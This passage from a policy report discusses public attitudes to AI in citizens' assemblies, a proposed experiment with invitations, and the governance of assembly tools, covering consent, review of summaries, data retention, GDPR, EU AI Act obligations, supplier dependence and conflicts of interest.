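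Another possible reason is that each German read descriptions of both kinds, which drew attention to the difference. Americans and Britons read only one description, as people do when they open a real invitation. If the contrast increased the German penalty, the penalty would be smaller with real invitations. If the order of the descriptions was recorded, researchers could check this in the German data by comparing responses to only the first description each person read. With about 925 people in each group, they would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.30 points.

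People who saw greater risks in AI again reacted more negatively on most measures, which suggests that this part of the German result applies elsewhere. The size of the effects probably doesn't apply to assemblies, because a campaign chatbot represents an opponent and talks to one person alone, while an assembly's tools are supposed to serve all sides. Assemblies may still face negative reactions, since in the United Kingdom the chatbot lowered expected positive impact by about 0.5 points when the contact was meant only to inform, compared with 0.1 when it was meant to persuade. People may mind AI more when they would otherwise have welcomed the conversation.

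AI may also attract some people. The chatbot's effect on willingness to take part was more favourable among Britons who usually avoid political conversations than among those who don't. This fits the comments Fulay and colleagues' participants made about not being judged.

### Disclosure, human checks and opting out

People say they want openness about AI, even though in the German survey learning about it lowered respondents' interest. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a Portuguese survey in which transparency and strong regulation were the most important factors in building trust in AI in public administration. The Turku students asked for disclosure of AI use in teaching and coursework, and for the freedom not to use generative AI unless it is central to a course. These findings are compatible, because someone may want to know about AI so that they can avoid it.

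No published experiment in a mini-public seems to have randomly varied human review or the right to opt out. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's German paper lists transparency, user control and opt-in among the features that future studies should test. An opt-out might keep people who would otherwise decline to take part, but it could also separate members by attitude, with enthusiasts at the AI tables and sceptics at the others. Opting out also works better for some tasks than for others. A member can easily turn down a translation app, but if they keep their words out of an AI summary, the group's account may omit their views.

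### People who never attended

Most people affected by an assembly's recommendations won't have been invited to take part. Surveys of the wider public mostly ask about AI in government generally. The Finnish innovation fund Sitra held a national discussion in September 2025, and its *Summary* reports that Finns want AI to support people and not to decide independently. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2020 survey covering 142 countries, in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. Officials who commission an assembly may therefore overestimate how readily the public will accept an assembly's use of AI.

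The closest evidence on outsiders comes from Fulay and colleagues' study, in which people who saw the display without having been interviewed trusted the result much more than people who saw only the decision. But those who saw the display had also voted, which most of the public would not have done. A direct test would show people the same recommendations and tell them, at random, that the summarising was done by AI, by staff, or by AI with staff checking it.

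### A study that could settle the question

Organisers could test the competing explanations by randomly sending each invitee one of two versions of a real invitation. One would promise that people will run and record every discussion. The other would explain that AI will help with a named task, such as summarising, at some tables. Organisers would then randomly assign those who accept the AI version to tables with or without AI, and seat everyone who accepts the other version at tables without it, so both invitations would be truthful.

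| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rates for the two letters | Whether mentioning AI puts people off |
| Tables with and without AI, among people who accepted the AI letter | How using AI affects ratings |
| Tables without AI, between the two letters | Whether the AI letter attracts people who rate sessions differently |
| The same person's answers before and after | Whether people change their minds |

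The effect on invitations is difficult to test because so few people accept them. If 3% of people accept a letter that doesn't mention AI, and mentioning it reduces acceptance by the same proportion as in the German survey, acceptance would fall to about 2.5%. Organisers would need to send roughly 19,000 letters of each kind, or 38,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. This is feasible for a national process, since Finland's Citizens' Parliament invited 30,000 people.

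Testing a separate letter for each of the twelve tasks would require about 250,000 invitations. It would be more practical to test one or two tasks in the letters and compare the others at the assembly tables. Using the same design and questions in several assemblies would let researchers combine the results. A short survey of people who declined would also help.

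## Who decides what AI may do, and under what rules

By the time people are invited to an assembly that uses AI, someone has usually chosen a tool, decided how much to say about it and agreed with a supplier where the recordings will go. Official guidance covers some of these decisions and EU law covers others, but organisers must still make most of them themselves.

### An assembly decides on live summaries

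Suppose a council asks 40 residents, chosen by lottery, to advise it on housing. They sit at five tables of eight. The operator proposes software that records the discussion at each table and shows a summary on a screen every 20 minutes.

The council, an independent oversight group or the members could approve the use of AI. The arm's-length rule is a reason not to leave the decision to the council, which has a stake in the recommendations. The members have the strongest claim to decide because the software would record what they say, but on the first morning they know little about it. A sensible compromise is to let the oversight group test the software and reject it if it performs badly. If it passes, the members vote after seeing it summarise a practice discussion. The oversight group has to decide alone on any software used before the members are chosen, such as the lottery software.

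The invitation should mention the proposal to use AI, even though the German survey suggests this will put some people off. Otherwise, people will find out on arrival, after arranging childcare or time off work. The invitation should also name the task, identify who will check the summaries and explain that members can refuse. Chwalisz and colleagues report that practitioners often struggle to explain how and why they use AI, and call for plain guidance for participants.

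A majority of members can decide whether the assembly uses the software, but they can't consent to recording on behalf of someone who objects. Suppose 33 members agree and seven don't. If organisers seat everyone at random at five tables of eight and switch the software off wherever someone objects, each table has an 18% chance of keeping it, and on average about four of the five would have it switched off.

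Seating the seven objectors together would keep the software running at four tables but separate members by their attitude to it. Another option is to pause the recording when an objector speaks and have a note-taker add that person's points to the summary. Objectors could then stay at their tables and still contribute to the summary, although other people's recorded replies may reveal the objectors' views. Anyone who can't accept that needs a table without recording.

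Someone also has to review the summaries. If five tables produce 15 summaries an hour and each takes four minutes to check against the transcript, checking them would take one person the whole hour. With one summary per table per hour, it would take 20 minutes. Members should then have a few minutes to correct their own table's summary, because they know what they meant.

Members may disagree about a correction, or notice an error only when they read the final report. The OECD wants governments to give people clear ways to seek redress. It points to the Netherlands, where a public register of government algorithms includes guidance on how to object to decisions based on them. In the housing assembly, members could have 30 days to appeal to the oversight group. For appeals to have much effect, the group would need the power to order a correction or withdraw a summary.

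The last choice is who keeps the recordings. The table shows one reasonable set of rules.

| Material | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | The operator | Until members have approved their table's summaries |
| Transcripts, with codes instead of names | The operator | Until the period for appeals ends |
| Approved summaries and corrections | The council, which publishes them | Permanently |

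The council never receives the audio or transcripts, so officials can't look up what a particular resident said about them. If organisers delete these records early, nobody can later check whether the software transcribed some members less accurately than others, so organisers should check this before they delete anything.

### The OECD's guardrails

In its 2026 advice to governments, the OECD groups the risks of using AI in citizen participation into ethical, operational and exclusion risks, public resistance, and the risk of doing nothing. It recommends "guardrails", which limit harm, and "enablers", such as staff training, to address these risks. It also wants citizens to help shape the tools.

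The most concrete guardrail is that governments should offer in-person or low-tech ways to take part, and spend some of what AI saves on providing them. In the housing assembly, one table could record its points on cards. That table might still lose influence if it submits 15 cards and the others submit ten pages of polished text. Asking every table for one page of main points would avoid this.

The OECD says AI should complement human work, and that governments shouldn't replace participation with simulated citizens. It warns of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it, which is a reason to give reviewers enough time and a transcript.

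Some of the OECD's advice is too general to apply. For example, it says that to protect the quality of deliberation, governments should "choose carefully AI tools to enforce equality and fairness". The OECD itself says that governments lack practical guidance. Its list of guardrails also doesn't give individual participants the right to refuse a tool, and a low-tech alternative helps only if they are free to choose it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung co-financed the work, which features the foundation's Forum Against Fakes as a case.

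### DemocracyNext's test

Chwalisz and colleagues, writing for DemocracyNext, start from the members' abilities and use a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer. A tool is complementary if people keep the underlying ability when they stop using it, as people trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. If the ability declines, the tool is competitive. Chwalisz and colleagues apply this distinction to seven abilities: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

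The same summary software can sum up a discussion for a group or help the group practise doing it. One group might read the software's finished list of themes and move on, while another compares it with a list of its own and argues about the differences. If the screen fails the next day, only the second group will have had practice in summing up a discussion.

A Japanese tool called Cartographer shows how small the difference can be between helping members express their opinions and steering them. After an expert has spoken, it asks each member what they think and what they don't yet understand. The group reviews everyone's answers on a screen before talking, which helps quieter members start on equal terms. But if the questions steer people towards certain positions, members may mistake the software's framing for their own opinion. Shutaro Aoyama, one of the tool's developers, calls this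 "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience).

Chwalisz and colleagues think automating transcription, translation, captioning and scheduling does almost no harm to members' abilities. They see a real drawback in having AI draft summaries or filter lists of questions, but think the gain in speed or reach may justify it. They object most to handing over facilitation or the work of making sense of a discussion.

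Nobody has properly applied the test to most of these tools, so Chwalisz and colleagues mainly reason about what is likely to happen. They cite a study in which people who had used AI for ten minutes on maths and reading tasks did worse once they no longer had it. The study makes the concern plausible, but its tasks were very different from a group discussion. One of the four people who wrote the paper runs Dembrane, whose software is among its examples of good use.

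### The case against a strict test

A strict version of the test would forbid any tool that does work members could do themselves, which would be expensive. Suppose human note-takers cost €4,000 over four days and transcription software costs €500. The €3,500 difference could pay for childcare or some hours of interpreting, which some members need to take part.

People who can't take part don't strengthen any of the seven abilities. The test compares members who use a tool with members who don't, so it can miss people who attend only because the tool exists. A Turkish speaker who relies on imperfect machine translation may learn less about dialogue than one who has an interpreter, but still learns more than one who stays at home. The OECD makes a related point about inaction: some processes may never happen if organisers can't afford to staff them.

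The assembly also exists for the residents who aren't members. If a tool helps 40 members write better housing policy for a town of 50,000, most residents will care more about the policy than about whether the members got better at sorting ideas. Many members will serve only once, so they may have little chance to use what they learned.

Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They ask when people should accept a tool that measurably improves a recommendation if members understand the result but couldn't have produced it themselves, and they doubt that there is a single answer. In reply to the wider objection, they argue that democracies need many people who can run and sustain deliberation, and that people acquire these abilities only through practice. That is a good reason to prefer tools that leave members some of the work, but a weaker one for rejecting a tool when the work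 would otherwise not get done.

### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing information that reveals political opinions unless an exception applies. A recording of an assembly almost always reveals such opinions. The most obvious exception for an assembly is explicit consent, though national law may give public bodies another basis.

Consent must be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. It is hard to call consent free if members who refuse would lose their seats. Offering a real alternative to being recorded is therefore close to a legal requirement for organisers who rely on consent.

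Data protection law still applies to a transcript with the names removed if someone could work out who spoke. Members also talk about people who haven't consented to it, and may mention a neighbour's illness or a brother's politics. Facilitators can ask members not to identify others, and reviewers can delete identifying details before anyone else sees the transcript.

The law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. In the housing assembly, the operator would normally be a controller, perhaps jointly with the council, and the software company a processor. If the company used the recordings to improve its own products, it would become a controller for that purpose and need its own legal basis. The OECD warns that deleting personal information from an AI system can be technically difficult. A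 member who withdraws consent later may therefore be unable to get their words removed, so the contract should forbid the company to train models on the recordings.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets stricter rules for systems that pose greater risks. Most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Act's transparency duties matter most for assemblies. The law firm Paul Weiss says in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* that these duties require openness about AI but don't restrict what people may use it for.

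Companies that provide AI systems must make sure people know when they are dealing with one, and must mark generated content so that software can detect it. Organisations that use the systems must label deepfakes and tell people about emotion recognition. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This last duty doesn't apply if people have reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, according to Pearl Cohen's *European Commission publishes final guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says people must receive the required information by the time they first interact with the system or are exposed to its output.

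A chatbot that answers members' questions clearly falls under these rules. A live summary probably doesn't need a visible label, because members aren't talking to the software and the operator isn't publishing the text to inform the public. The final report is meant to inform the public, but an operator who reviews it and takes responsibility for it could publish it without saying that AI wrote most of it. Organisers who want members and the public to know about the use of AI therefore have to promise to disclose more than the Act requires.

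The EU AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or face. A tool that assesses the mood of a discussion meets this definition if it detects anger in members' voices, but not if it only scores the tone of a transcript.

### Whether assembly tools count as high-risk

Providers may sell high-risk AI systems in the EU only after assessing them. One high-risk category covers AI intended to influence an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. According to the European Commission's *Recital 62*, the aim is to protect the right to vote from undue outside interference and to prevent harm to democracy and the rule of law.

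*Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, sets out the two conditions in the European Commission's draft guidelines. The system must be meant to influence voters, not just capable of affecting votes, and people must be directly exposed to its output. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

The examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* include chatbots that persuade voters to back a policy and tools that match voters with parties. They exclude neutral chatbots that give information about voting procedures and software that counts ballots. None of the examples mentions citizens' assemblies, so the answers below are inferences.

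| Use of AI | High-risk as a tool for influencing votes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries for members who will vote on recommendations | Almost certainly not | The members' vote isn't an election or referendum |
| A chatbot that neutrally explains an assembly's report before a referendum | Probably not | Its purpose is to inform |
| A chatbot that urges voters to back the assembly's proposal in a referendum | Yes | Its purpose is to persuade voters, who use it directly |
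| AI-led discussions for the public just before an election | Unclear | Organisers may want to affect turnout or how people choose |

The draft guidelines include systems meant to affect turnout, which matters for proposals such as Deliberation Day. AI facilitation designed to get more people to vote could be high-risk even if it favoured no party. The category gives members of ordinary assemblies almost no protection, because it doesn't cover a tool that distorts their recommendations.

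The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of the AI Act's dates shortly before they took effect. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people about AI and labelling published text | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking generated content, for certain systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
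| High-risk uses, including influencing votes and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

In December 2026, the transparency duties therefore apply, but the rules for these high-risk systems do not yet. The EU attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

The amendment made two other changes that affect organisers. It softened the duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee a particular level. It also extended a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, so that it no longer covers only providers of high-risk systems. An organiser might be able to use it to check whether speech recognition works worse for one ethnic group, but only if the data are strictly necessary and the safeguards are in place.

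### Dependence on suppliers

Many assembly tools run on models from a few large companies. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that a price rise or a political dispute could cut organisers off from a model. An assembly that lost access might have to stop unless it had kept facilitators who can work with cards and flip charts.

Open-source software reduces this dependence because anyone may run, study and change it. The OECD reports that the ten best-rated participation platforms in a 2025 ranking were all open source. It cautions that the label can mislead when applied to AI, which consists of code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A company may release the weights but not the data. Organisers can still run such a model on their own computers, so they don't have to send recordings elsewhere, but they can't find out what data it was trained on.

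Many local authorities don't have the skills to run a model, so a shared public service is more realistic for a small town than hosting its own. The British government's AI incubator is building open-source tools, including Consult, for all levels of public administration. Chwalisz and colleagues favour models built by public institutions, such as Spain's ALIA, though they accept that these may be expensive and perform less well at first.

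The OECD advises buyers to secure ownership of their data, a way to leave the contract and compatibility with other systems when they negotiate with a supplier. Organisers should also ask the supplier not to change the model during the assembly, since an update between two weekends could alter how it summarises similar discussions.

Chwalisz and colleagues suspect that pressure to win tenders and cut costs affects which tools assemblies get. This can happen through the scoring of bids. For example, if two companies bid to run an assembly, the cheaper bid might get full marks for price and the other proportionally fewer.

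| Bid | Price | Quality mark | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human facilitators, with software for transcripts | €100,000 | 95% | 42 + 38 = 80 | 28 + 57 = 85 |
| Automated facilitation | €70,000 | 60% | 60 + 24 = 84 | 40 + 36 = 76 |

The winning bid depends on how the tender criteria are weighted, so a council can choose automated facilitation without discussing whether it wants a human facilitator. Making human facilitation a condition of the tender would force the council to have that discussion first.

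### When AI companies pay for or supply the assembly

Conflicts of interest are greatest when the subject is AI itself. Meta, which makes AI chatbots and agents, commissioned the Community Forums of 2023 and 2024 on how such products should behave. A company can run an honest process and still benefit from the choice of question. For example, asking how chatbots should treat their users takes for granted that the chatbots will exist, and leaves out the question of which ones companies should be allowed to release.

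Advisers and funders can bring competing interests to a project, as in Nesta's workshops on Consult and Magic Notes. The advisory group included staff from the organisations behind both tools, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the project. Taking part increased people's trust in the public sector's use of AI. This may reflect what they learned, and nothing suggests that the advisers influenced it. But toolmakers stand to gain from such a result, so a stricter design would let them answer questions but not advise on the process.

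The same separation would suit an assembly on AI. A funder could pay into a budget that an independent operator controls. The funder would have no say over the question, the speakers or the publication of results. The oversight group should exclude anyone with a financial interest in the tools, and organisers should publish the contracts.

Assembly members may judge AI partly by how well the software at their table works. An impressive summary could make them favour looser regulation, while a clumsy one could make them dismiss the risks of much more powerful systems. Buying the software from a company that isn't funding the assembly doesn't prevent this. With only five tables, organisers can avoid the problem by having people write the summaries.
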